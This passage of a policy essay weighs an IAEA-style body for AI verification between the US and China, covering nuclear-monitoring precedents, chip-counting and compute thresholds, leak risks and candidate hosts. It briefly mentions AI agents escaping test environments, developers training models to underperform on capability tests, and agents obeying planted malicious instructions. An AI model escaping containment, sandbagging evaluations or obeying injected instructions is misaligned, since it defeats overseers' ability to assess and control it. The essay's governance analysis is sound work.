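That October the agency let Chinese scientists watch its staff collect samples near the plant, but China kept its ban. In September 2024 the two governments announced that China would join long-term monitoring under the IAEA, take its own samples, and then gradually resume imports. Chinese scientists collected sea water alongside colleagues from South Korea and Switzerland in October 2024 and February 2025, analysed it in their own laboratories, and found nothing abnormal. In June 2025 China reopened its market to seafood from all but ten of Japan's 47 prefectures, citing its own results as one reason.

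Sampling by China led Beijing to start lifting its ban, which two years of IAEA assurances had not done. The results were much the same as before, but a Chinese laboratory had produced them. Beijing may never have doubted the agency's figures and may simply have wanted a dignified way to end a ban that was no longer useful. Even then, it needed its own results to cite, and the IAEA helped by organising sampling that Japan could accept on its territory.

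In November 2025 China stopped importing Japanese seafood again, during a quarrel over remarks by Japan's prime minister about defending Taiwan. It reportedly told Japan that the water released from Fukushima needed more monitoring, though no one had published a worse measurement. Independent checking can remove an honest doubt, but a government that wants a pretext can raise the doubt again. Seawater is also an easy case because samples contain no Japanese secrets, whereas a Chinese laboratory that tested an American AI model might learn a good deal about how it works.

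Despite all this, China still takes part in the agency's work. It has a seat on the Board, pays the second-largest share of the regular budget, and publicizes the agency's approval when it gets it. China's state nuclear company still promotes its Linglong One reactor, which passed an IAEA safety review in 2016, as the first small modular design to do so.

### How far the United States controls the agency

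The United States pays about a quarter of the agency's regular budget and has used that money as leverage. In 1982, after the General Conference rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials, the United States suspended its participation and payments until the agency confirmed the next year that Israel remained a full member. In September 2025, Iran proposed a resolution against attacks on nuclear plants, with China and Russia among the co-sponsors, and then withdrew it. The Associated Press reported, citing Western diplomats, that American officials had raised the possibility of cutting the agency's funding.

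The Board condemned Israel within days of its 1981 attack on Iraq's Tamuz 1 reactor, but it has not condemned the attacks on Iran. On the first day of the 2025 war, Grossi reminded the Board that its members had declared any armed attack on peaceful nuclear plants a violation of the UN Charter, but he did not say whether the attack on Iran was one.

The agency's senior appointments give less support to the idea of American control. Only the first of its six Directors General was American. Two were Swedish, and the others came from Egypt, Japan and Argentina. In recent years a Chinese official has run the technical cooperation department and a Russian has run the nuclear energy department, while Europeans have headed safeguards. But the cable about Amano suggests that an official's nationality is a poor guide to their loyalty.

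Washington has also failed to get its way on important questions. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had exposed the Niger forgeries, won a third term in 2005 after the United States tried to replace him. The *Washington Post* reported that American intelligence had listened to his calls with Iranian diplomats, looking for something to use against him. Washington probably wouldn't have needed to do that if it controlled the agency. But if the report is right, Washington could learn what Iran told the Director General in confidence even if no one at the agency leaked it.

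No published case shows American officials changing an IAEA measurement. American influence is easier to see in the tips the agency receives, in its budget and in the votes of its Board, where China has one of 35 votes and no veto. In 2025 the agency's inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field, and it drew conclusions for 179 states. Hardly any of those conclusions led to a dispute. Disputes arise when the inspected state and the United States are adversaries, and every case before an AI body between Washington and Beijing would involve adversaries.

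## 2023–2026: Proposals to copy the IAEA for AI

### What people meant by an "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three founders of OpenAI, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, argued in *Governance of superintelligence* that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for AI systems far more capable than people. Any project above a set level of capability, or of resources such as compute, would come under an international authority that could inspect systems, order audits, test for compliance with safety standards and limit how widely developers deployed a model. Projects below that level would be exempt. The founders hoped that tracking compute and energy use would make the scheme workable. Companies could adopt parts of it voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow.

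António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, soon supported the idea. But OpenAI had described the agency in one paragraph that did not explain who would control it or how it would gain access to a Chinese laboratory. Others filled in the details in different ways. In 2023, Maas and Villalobos found seven kinds of international AI institution in the literature, according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026).

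The proposal closest to OpenAI's idea is an inspectorate that checks companies and data centres directly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives the most detailed version. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) instead proposes a certifier, the International AI Organization, which would check whether each country regulates its own developers to an agreed standard, much as the UN's aviation body audits national aviation authorities. Member states could refuse to sell AI chips to a country that failed, or to import products that rely on its AI. A certifier would see fewer company secrets than an inspectorate, so it would have less to leak. But the US government would learn only whether China's regulators were doing their job, and would still have to trust those regulators' account of what Chinese models can do.

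Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, preferred a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses published science. Because such a panel relies on published work, it doesn't need access to laboratories, but it also can't report on models that developers keep private.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) said that the search for a single institution had faded by March 2024. It predicted a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with nobody in overall charge. The United States and China could then exchange incident notices in one body without accepting inspectors from another. A government that disliked one body could also set up a competitor.

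The UN Secretary-General's advisory body of 39 experts considered an international AI agency but did not yet recommend one. In its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (September 2024), it recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network and a fund to help poorer countries, a framework for data, and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. The experts thought that if the risks became more serious and more concentrated, states might need a body with powers to monitor and verify. The scientific panel released its first assessment in July 2026 (Accascina 2026, *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*).

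The idea of an agency returned that autumn, after several companies reported that AI agents had escaped from their test environments. Norway and Finland proposed an institution that would set standards, make verification possible and bring governments together when AI passed certain capability thresholds. The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, compared it to the IAEA (Anews, *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development*, 2026). Within a day or so the appeal had 22 signatories, including Germany, Spain and the European Commission. Diario de Pernambuco's *Grupo de países quer criar um órgão de supervisão global da IA* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain, France and Italy had not signed. In November Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel,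 *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). Altman and Brockman called for limits on AI capability the same month.

### Does AI need its own Hiroshima?

Afina and Lewis objected in 2023 that the IAEA grew out of a fear that everyone shared after Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do. They saw no hard scientific evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe. A *Foreign Affairs* article of September 2026, summarised in Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, raises the same difficulty after the escapes. The incidents alarmed Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and were remote from most people's lives, so they were unlikely to sustain political pressure for years.

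Belfield replies that tests of dangerous abilities can supply the evidence before a disaster does. The history of the IAEA suggests another reply. Hiroshima alone did not produce an inspectorate, since the Baruch Plan failed while the memory was fresh. The Soviet Union began to support inspections only in 1963, mainly because it was worried about West Germany's nuclear industry. A shared worry about a third party's AI, such as a terrorist group's, might likewise lead Washington and Beijing to cooperate sooner than a general fear of the technology would. Two governments also need less public support to exchange information than to agree a treaty that restricts a whole industry.

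### The IAEA's tools, one at a time

Krawec looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states, whereas most of this debate is about whether to copy or reject the agency as a whole. She takes no position on whether the world needs an IAEA for AI. Of the three tools she works out in most detail, she rates one highly feasible, one moderately feasible and one hardly feasible.

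**Declarations.** Every IAEA inspection starts from what the state has declared. AI developers already publish "system cards", documents that describe a new model's abilities, risks and test results. Krawec suggests adding summaries of compute use, known cases of misuse and the results of attempts to break the model's safeguards. This resembles an IAEA scheme under which states volunteer information, such as trade data, that they have no legal duty to provide. She rates the proposal moderately feasible, because it depends on companies' willingness to disclose.

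In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues borrow the IAEA's distinction between correct and complete declarations. An inspector can check correctness by rerunning a test on a declared model, but checking completeness requires finding undeclared models, which is much harder.

The heads of private companies would make these declarations, and critics often treat that as a decisive difference from nuclear weapons. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* points out that company heads decide when to release models that could help others do great harm. Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, thinks this is a reason to change who is in charge. His *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* asks why governments leave alone a technology that its own makers compare to weapons material.

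Private ownership need not prevent inspection. The IAEA makes its agreements with states, which then require their companies to admit inspectors, and it has inspected commercial nuclear plants this way for decades. The US government has also shown that it can overrule an AI company. In 2026 it used export controls to take Anthropic's most capable model offline for everyone, then restored access for roughly a hundred American institutions two weeks later, as Accascina describes. Expertise is a harder problem, because companies know far more about their models than governments do. *The Open-Weight Paradox* warns that the industry could end up steering its own inspectors.

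**Accounting.** The counterpart to a list of nuclear material is a confidential inventory of the hardware in a data centre, including the cooling equipment. Krawec rates it the least feasible of the three because no existing authority could demand one. Technically, it could work better than nuclear accounting because chips can be counted in whole units, whereas inspectors at a reprocessing plant struggle to tell a theft of plutonium from a measurement error.

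Inspectors could check a random sample of chips instead of counting them all. Suppose a site lists 100,000 chips by serial number and location, and 1% of them are missing or altered. If inspectors pick entries at random and ask to see those chips, the chance that *n* checks all miss the problem is about 0.99ⁿ. Checking 300 chips, or 0.3% of the total, would take an afternoon and have about a 95% chance of exposing the fraud. This works only if the operator does not know in advance which chips the inspectors will choose.

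Inspectors could check a data centre's design by comparing its power supply, cooling and cabling with the operator's description, as the IAEA does with a new nuclear plant. The cabling matters because thousands of chips can train one large model efficiently only if they exchange data very fast.

The design of a training run is harder to check. Belfield suggests that developers submit a "safety case" before training. This is a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, like those regulators require for nuclear power stations, and it would include the abilities the developer expects the model to have. But Belfield also notes that people often learn what a model can do only after training it. A full plan of the run would also contain the methods a developer most wants to hide.

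A seal on a server rack would show whether anyone had removed a chip, and a camera would show someone carrying one out, but neither would show what the chips had been computing. Some researchers therefore want to build a similar check into the chip itself. For instance, an auditor could send randomly chosen chips a mathematical challenge that they can answer in time only if they are not busy with a secret training run. The auditor would learn whether a chip was in use, but not what it was computing.

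Plutonium traces exposed North Korea's false declaration to the IAEA, but training an AI model leaves no comparable residue for inspectors to sample in a data centre. Heat and electricity use are the closest equivalents, and Krawec proposes research on estimating them from satellite images, but they indicate how heavily the machines were used, not what they produced.

Inspectors would have to test a model to find out what it can do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that the comparison with the IAEA therefore fails, because an inspector can count centrifuges without being able to design one, but must be as capable as an AI to check its capability. That is too strong as a general rule, since an examiner can often see that a program runs, or that an attempted hack succeeded, without being able to write either. The argument is much stronger when a developer trains its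 model to do badly on tests. Inspectors would then be looking for an ability that the model does not show, and would need staff or AI tools about as good as the developer's own.

The IAEA can sometimes enter a building two hours after asking. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) can launch a "challenge inspection" of a suspected violator on 12 hours' notice, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). Short-notice inspections would work for hardware, because 12 hours is too little time to empty a large data centre.

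IAEA-style inspection would fail for AI models because a developer could copy a model to another site and delete the original before inspectors arrived. A hypothetical model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection of 10 billion bits a second could transfer it in 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

Brundage has the same worry about the time between a decision to break the rules and the dangerous result. The 2015 nuclear deal aimed to keep Iran about a year from a bomb, which left time to negotiate. He thinks some important changes in AI might take hours, minutes or even seconds, though nobody knows yet. He tentatively suggests using AI systems as auditors, since they could watch all the time and would improve along with the systems they watched. Each government would then want to know who had trained the auditor.

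**Third-party information.** The most promising tool Krawec discusses is the IAEA's database of public information. Twice a day, software searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media posts for nuclear keywords, tags each result by country and facility, and ranks it by likely relevance. Analysts then each spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding the results. An AI version could collect model releases, patents and shipping records for chips. Krawec rates it highly feasible because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission.

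*Verification methods for international AI agreements* divides the possible checks into three groups: those that need little or no access to the suspected country, those that need its approval, and those that need rules about advanced hardware. The checks that need no approval are the easiest to start, but they reveal the least about unreleased models. Governments could fill some of this gap with their own intelligence, but this would bring the kind of disputes over sources that Iran and Russia have had with the IAEA.

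Krawec attributes the IAEA's success to comparing these streams of information. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further, crediting the agency's layers of monitoring with uncovering Iran's secret enrichment plants. But an exile group had named the sites before inspectors went there. The agency's strength in that case was confirming a lead, and an AI agency would probably need leads too.

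### How far chips resemble uranium

The best argument for copying the IAEA is that advanced AI, like a bomb, requires scarce physical goods. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) made this point, though it otherwise stressed the differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Belfield thinks chips would be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each item on the main international control list for nuclear-related goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. These companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The most advanced AI chips make up less than 1% of high-end chips and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips, so a registry could leave out nearly everything the industry makes.

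Training sites are also hard to hide if they keep growing. Belfield cites a projection that a training run in 2030 could use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4 did. It would need tens of millions of chips and draw 5 gigawatts, as much power as a city of a million people.

An inspector can measure uranium to tell whether it has been enriched, but can't tell from examining a chip whether it was used to train a dangerous model or to answer customers' questions. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is a general-purpose technology, and that the nuclear comparison makes people too hopeful about controlling how models spread.

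Model weights fit the analogy even less. Nuclear accounting works because material can only be in one place at a time, so a theft leaves less material than the records show. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original in place, so the records would still balance and no improvement in measurement would reveal the theft. Instead of counting, inspectors could audit security by checking who has access to the weights and how well a company guards them.

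The count of chips also becomes less informative as training methods improve. The amount of uranium that the IAEA counts as enough for a bomb stays the same from one year to the next, but an equivalent threshold for AI would keep shrinking. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, manages about 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, and training might achieve 40% of that. A run of 10²⁶ operations over 90 days then needs

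10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 7.8 million seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by two thirds each year, about 3,600 chips could do the same work after two years. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, the site's power use would fall from about 45 megawatts to 5, which an ordinary industrial building might draw.

Belfield acknowledged in 2024 that his scheme would be much less attractive if algorithms improved significantly or if developers learned to spread training over many sites. He treated 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny and expected governments to raise it over time. An agency that inspected only training runs above that threshold would have missed most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026.

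Counting chips would still be useful. Of two developers with equally good methods, the one with more chips can usually do more, and the number of chips limits how many copies of a finished model can run at once. An inventory would therefore give a rival a rough idea of the scale on which a country could use AI, but much less information about how good that country's best model is.

### Belfield's route to data-centre inspections

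Belfield does not expect governments to accept inspectors soon. He proposes building an International AI Agency in five phases, starting from what governments were already doing in 2024.

In the first phase, national AI safety institutes test the next generation of models and learn which risks are real. In the second, the institutes build secure ways to share test data and warnings, such as the date on which a company plans to begin a training run. If they agree on the best way to run a test and all use it in their own countries, that method becomes an international standard. In the third, governments would use the international AI summits that began in 2023 to agree on risk thresholds and on what developers must do at each one.

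Light monitoring begins in the fourth phase. The agency checks whether companies have published what they promised, compares their statements with the findings of independent testers, and tries out remote checks on chips. Inspectors do not enter data centres until the fifth phase, and then they visit only the largest. To protect trade secrets, they might only check randomly chosen chips or racks for signs of tampering with the remote monitoring. Belfield's precedent for this caution is the 1990s lobbying by American drug companies against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention, which they feared would expose their secrets.

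Two years on, the first phase has largely happened. The United States and Britain both test new models under voluntary agreements with the main American companies. The later phases have not followed. Accascina found in July 2026 that no multilateral body had technical staff who could examine a laboratory's work.

The plan's timetable now looks too slow. Belfield compares it with that of the IAEA, which took well over a decade after its founding to reach its standard inspection agreement. He assumed a new generation of frontier models every one to two years. Anthropic alone reported three new internal models between August and November 2026. The early phases might still be quick, because they need no treaty. But an agency that had to renegotiate its tests for every generation would always be inspecting models from the previous one.

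Enforcement is the other weak point, as it is for the IAEA. Wasil's examples show how much it depends on the great powers. The OPCW suspended Syria's privileges in 2021 for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but stronger measures failed in the Security Council, where Russia backed Syria. In 2024 the United States determined that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, and no official OPCW investigation followed. The *Foreign Affairs* article goes further and doubts that the nuclear regime was the main reason proliferation was limited. South Korea and Taiwan gave up their weapons programmes under American pressure, and Sweden and Switzerland did so because of the cost. India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea built the bomb anyway.

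Belfield proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", under which the countries that make advanced chips would refuse to sell large quantities to any state that did not meet the agency's standards. The refusal would not need a Security Council vote, and it would hurt quickly because stockpiled chips soon become outdated. *The Open-Weight Paradox* notes that in the nuclear case, states, not the IAEA, control exports. The AI agency would likewise depend on the chip-making countries to act together.

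This threat might work on a country that buys all its chips abroad, but it could hardly work on the United States, whose companies design most of them. China already faces American controls and makes chips of its own. Belfield argues that Beijing would at least gain a way to get the controls loosened, which is a real incentive. But it would also be submitting to an agency whose penalties America's allies controlled.

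Vadim Kozyulin of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy told Lenta.ru in October 2026 that verification was "practically impossible", because advanced projects are secret and AI spreads quickly to huge numbers of users. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025), by contrast, outlines several workable approaches. The disagreement is partly about what to verify, since a few dozen giant data centres are much easier to check than every drone and telephone. Kozyulin was answering calls for a comprehensive ban, and Harack accepts that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would meet severe political difficulties.

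### Inspecting the two leaders

Comparisons with the IAEA often overlook which states it inspects. The agency's main job is to check that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. The United States and China show it only the civilian plants they have chosen to list. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would count chips in countries such as Brazil and Germany but see only what the United States and China chose to show it. This would poorly serve rivals who want to know about each other's best systems, because the strictest inspections would fall on other countries.

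The bargain behind the inspections would not carry over to AI either. States without nuclear weapons accepted safeguards partly in return for nuclear fuel and technology, which the nuclear powers could supply. Belfield wants his agency to share the benefits of AI similarly, which could attract countries with no frontier developers. Sharing those benefits would do little for the two countries that already have such developers, which could gain mainly knowledge of each other from the agency.

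Belfield sees an advantage in having every leading country in one body, since none could then undercut the others on safety. But he names three obstacles to including China: general hostility between the United States and China, Chinese anger at the chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. He concludes that an agency of American allies without China is more likely. It might do useful work on common standards, but it could not pass information between Washington and Beijing.

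A closer precedent for inspecting the leading AI states is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union admitted each other's inspectors from 1988. Those inspectors counted missiles without learning how the warheads worked, and American and Chinese inspectors could count chips in much the same way. Testing an unreleased model would reveal considerably more sensitive information to them, or to any agency that replaced them.

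## 2025–2026: Why a US-led, a UN or a Chinese-hosted body would each be distrusted

An AI inspectorate for the United States and China would need a host, and by December 2026 there were three candidates. OpenAI wanted the United States to build a global body around the country's own testing centre. The UN had a new scientific panel and a forum for governments, and China had founded an organisation in Shanghai. None of them yet received confidential information from both countries, so the distrust was mostly about what a host might do with it.

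### OpenAI's plan to build outward from CAISI

The American candidate, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the US Commerce Department, has the most practice. It tests AI models before developers release them. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI from May 2026.

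That same month, as President Trump arrived in China for a summit, OpenAI's vice-president of global affairs, Chris Lehane, suggested linking CAISI with the AI safety institutes of other countries. Lehane compared the result to the IAEA and said China could take part, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S*. It was unclear whether the Trump administration wanted that. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, thought talks with China were worthwhile but expected limited results, because each country still had to protect itself from the other.

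OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June, argued that the US government was well placed to shape global rules because it had classified intelligence, secure computers and experts in defence against biological and nuclear weapons. Under the blueprint, CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models and could recommend precautions but not block a release, according to a summary quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. In July Altman proposed a US-led forum that would provide "expert and impartial analysis" of what AI systems can do. The forum would also share technology with countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026).

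On 21 September, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* asked for a mechanism to fit national and international standards together, and for common measurements and incident reports. The company was especially worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. Common measurements would help any intermediary compare two countries' models.

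OpenAI's reasons for American leadership are less likely to appeal to Beijing. Mint's *OpenAI seeks US-led framework for global frontier AI standards* quotes the company's view that the United States is "well positioned to lead", partly because of its influence over global networks of finance, trade, defence and technology. OpenAI adds that leading now would help decide whether AI strengthens existing American and allied networks. Washington uses some of the same networks to enforce sanctions on Chinese companies. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) had also presented American state laws as the groundwork for a US-led global framework and a "democratic vision for AI", which fits poorly with inviting China.

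### Why Beijing would hesitate to give CAISI its data

CAISI's official duties are a reason to distrust it. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, created it in June 2025 by renaming and redirecting the US AI Safety Institute. In the announcement, his department directed it to represent American interests abroad and to help ensure "US dominance of international AI standards". The department also includes the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs chip export controls. A Chinese developer that told CAISI how much compute it used would therefore be giving that information to the department that decides which American chips it may buy.

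In September 2025 CAISI published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones. It found the DeepSeek models weaker and much less secure. AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated what it considered misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives, and the DeepSeek models did so about four times as often as the American ones. Lutnick presented the results as evidence that American AI "dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

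The measurements may well be right, and anyone with enough computing power can check them because DeepSeek publishes its model weights. But an intermediary would mostly test unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Beijing would have to trust the centre's results, even though the minister responsible for it had used its last report to promote American products.

Chinese officials have complained more about American trade policy than about testing. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi Jinping criticised limits on advanced chip exports and said that AI should be a "symphony" of international cooperation rather than one country's solo, according to La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*. Around that time, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model closer to the American frontier than many people in Silicon Valley had expected.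 *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) describes how Washington began to debate whether Chinese companies had copied abilities from American models. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions, and China's Ministry of Commerce accused the United States of double standards and "AI hegemonism".

The argument was about distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale" (The Next Web, "US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms", September 2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials defended it as a standard technique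 in talks in July, Reuters reported in November ("China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals"). An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people who knew the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The dispute over distillation makes an intermediary harder for both sides to trust. Chinese companies would have to open their records to a government that has publicly accused them of copying. American companies would worry about the test records, because a transcript of a model solving a hard problem is also good training material for a rival. Testers who gave a model 10,000 problems and 20 attempts at each would hold 200,000 transcripts. In 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved several smaller models by training them on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated with its own R1 model. An intermediary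 that stored raw test results could therefore leak a good part of a model's abilities even if it never had the weights.

The export controls that took Anthropic's two most advanced models offline in June 2026 also showed how quickly Washington can cut off access to American AI. The Commerce Department imposed them on 12 June, and the company could not fully restore the models until 1 July, according to Lawfare's October 2026 article on the administration's "De Facto AI Model Licensing System". Ten days before the controls, the President had signed an order that described government access to new models as voluntary and expressly ruled out licensing. Altman's forum would reward countries with access to technology, but this episode suggests that an American official could withdraw that access overnight. Participants at a meeting summarised by Tanner and colleagues said that many members of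 Pax Silica, a US-led group of countries that cooperates on chip and mineral supplies, wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American models.

The voluntary order also gives the lead on early access to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, while CAISI's parent institute only advises. Tanner and colleagues could not tell whether the new arrangement would be connected to CAISI's testing. If it were, Chinese test results might be held in an office close to the NSA, which had processed UNSCOM's recordings from Iraq.

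Chinese authorities have security complaints of their own. Xiao, deputy director of a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says that China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and that Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Accurate or not, the report gives Chinese officials a reason to refuse American testing software.

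These Chinese statements concern sanctions, export controls and the safety of American products, and none rejects OpenAI's plan by name. It is a modest inference that the same officials would distrust a body run from Washington. Xiao favours continued contact, and she criticises Beijing for not publishing its own goals for talks with the United States, which leaves Americans to set most of the agenda. She also wants experts to meet online or in third countries, so that they need not fear being refused a visa later because of a good-faith discussion.

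### The case for an American host

OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for CAISI to act as a "trusted technical institution" that can evaluate the most advanced systems and test their safeguards. OpenAI's strongest argument for this is CAISI's competence. CAISI already works with five leading developers, and testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon requires secret knowledge that few governments have. The IAEA also relied on the United States for much of its research and money, but still reached conclusions that Washington disliked.

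But the IAEA had a board with a guaranteed Soviet seat, rules that both superpowers had helped to write, and an office in neutral Vienna. An organisation that grew out of an American government department would start without any of these, and China would join after others had chosen the tests. Using classified knowledge also has a drawback, because the more a test depends on American secrets, the less the Americans can explain to China how they reached the result.

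Kydd's argument about biased mediators suggests that China might believe CAISI if it reported that an unreleased American system was dangerously strong, because an American agency gains little by admitting that. China would be much less likely to believe a CAISI report that American developers were holding back.

The Trump administration may not want to lead such a body in any case. It has rejected calls to slow AI development because it fears that a pause would help China catch up, according to The Standard's *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*.

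### The UN's panel and its Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two AI bodies through resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who assess research and report once a year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments discuss the subject with companies, academics and campaigners.

The US government disliked the idea from the beginning. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to assert central control and global governance of AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, according to the Associated Press. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China and most of America's allies voted in favour.

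The panel still produced its first report by July. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. Tanner and colleagues describe several findings that count as capability information. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15%. The length of software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. These figures are useful to a small country without its own experts, but they would probably not surprise an intelligence agency in Washington or Beijing.

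The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought that doing so would politicise the evidence. Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues still argued in Tech Policy Press that the report "does not establish its independence".

All 193 UN members had a place at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. In the more than 1,500 written submissions the organisers received, governments were the only group to put building countries' own AI abilities first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States attended but sent no one who could negotiate. Its representative, Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, talked about adoption and economic growth.

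China is friendlier to the UN. One of its vice-ministers for science promoted UN-led AI rules at a meeting in May, and a Chinese government research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for testing AI models at a UN telecommunications summit in July. Supporting the UN currently requires little of China, because no UN body asks to inspect its laboratories. China's disputes with the IAEA over Fukushima and the AUKUS submarines suggest that it would be less friendly to an inspectorate.

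Defenders of the UN cite its breadth. Guterres said in Shanghai that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*. But the British research institute Chatham House argues that the UN lacks the speed and skill to keep up with AI, that spending cuts are widening the gap, and that its search for consensus tends to produce the weakest text everyone can accept. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), the former American official R. David Edelman argues that if national governments struggle to keep pace, international organisations may struggle even more. He also observes that an "intergovernmental" body usually leaves out companies, which hold most of the knowledge about advanced AI.

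### What the UN bodies may receive

The panel's mandate is to analyse existing research, so it can use anything that scientists, companies or governments have published, as well as material people send it. But it cannot demand test results or enter buildings. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a late draft of the resolution, limits both bodies to non-military AI.

That limit is hard to apply to AI. The same model can find security flaws for a bank that wants to fix them or an army that wants to exploit them. Either government could call its best model a military matter and keep it out of the discussion.

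The panel's members are also not suited to keeping secrets. They are experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years, and many then return to jobs at universities or research institutes. The American law on sharing intelligence with the UN is another obstacle, because it might well cover a test based on classified knowledge of weapons, even though the model being tested is a commercial product.

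So the UN bodies could publish an agreed incident notice or compare two published perplexity figures, but they could not safely receive model weights or the results of an unreleased model's bioweapons test. The Dialogue also has only one more meeting under its current mandate, in New York in May 2027.

### Two fears about leaks

Governments would worry that the staff of a UN inspectorate with stronger powers might pass their secrets to rivals. The UN Charter asks the Secretary-General to hire from as many countries as possible, and it forbids staff to take instructions from any government. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who became a UN Under-Secretary-General, broke that rule by secretly working for the CIA before he defected in 1978.

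The risk grows with the number of people who see the data. As an invented example, suppose that each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking a state's data in a given year, and that they act independently. The chance of at least one leak among *n* people is then

1 − 0.999ⁿ

The risk is about 1% with ten people and nearly 18% with 193, one from each member state. A state that would accept a risk of at most 10%, like the one in the first invented example about sharing, could let about 105 people see its data. In reality, a foreign intelligence service would pick the most vulnerable employee rather than wait for chance, so keeping the group small reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

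The UN itself would have the opposite worry, that a government might use it for spying and so make it lose its access. This happened to UNSCOM, the UN commission whose equipment American intelligence used in Iraq. With AI, it could happen without any hidden equipment. Suppose a Chinese developer gives the UN an honest list of its chips that includes American chips US export rules forbid it to own. If Washington learned of the list, it could trace the smugglers and cut off the supply. After seeing the developer suffer for its honesty, China would probably send no more lists.

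Each obvious precaution creates another problem. Excluding Americans and Chinese from the staff would ease the fear of spies but also exclude the people who know most about advanced models. Admitting equal numbers from both countries would make the conclusions easier to trust but give each country's citizens access to the other's data. Forbidding the inspectorate to share anything it learns would protect the inspected state, but governments that learn nothing from the inspectorate will soon stop funding it.

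### WAICO's founding agreement

China's candidate is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in July 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Xi called it an answer to the Global South (the developing countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America).

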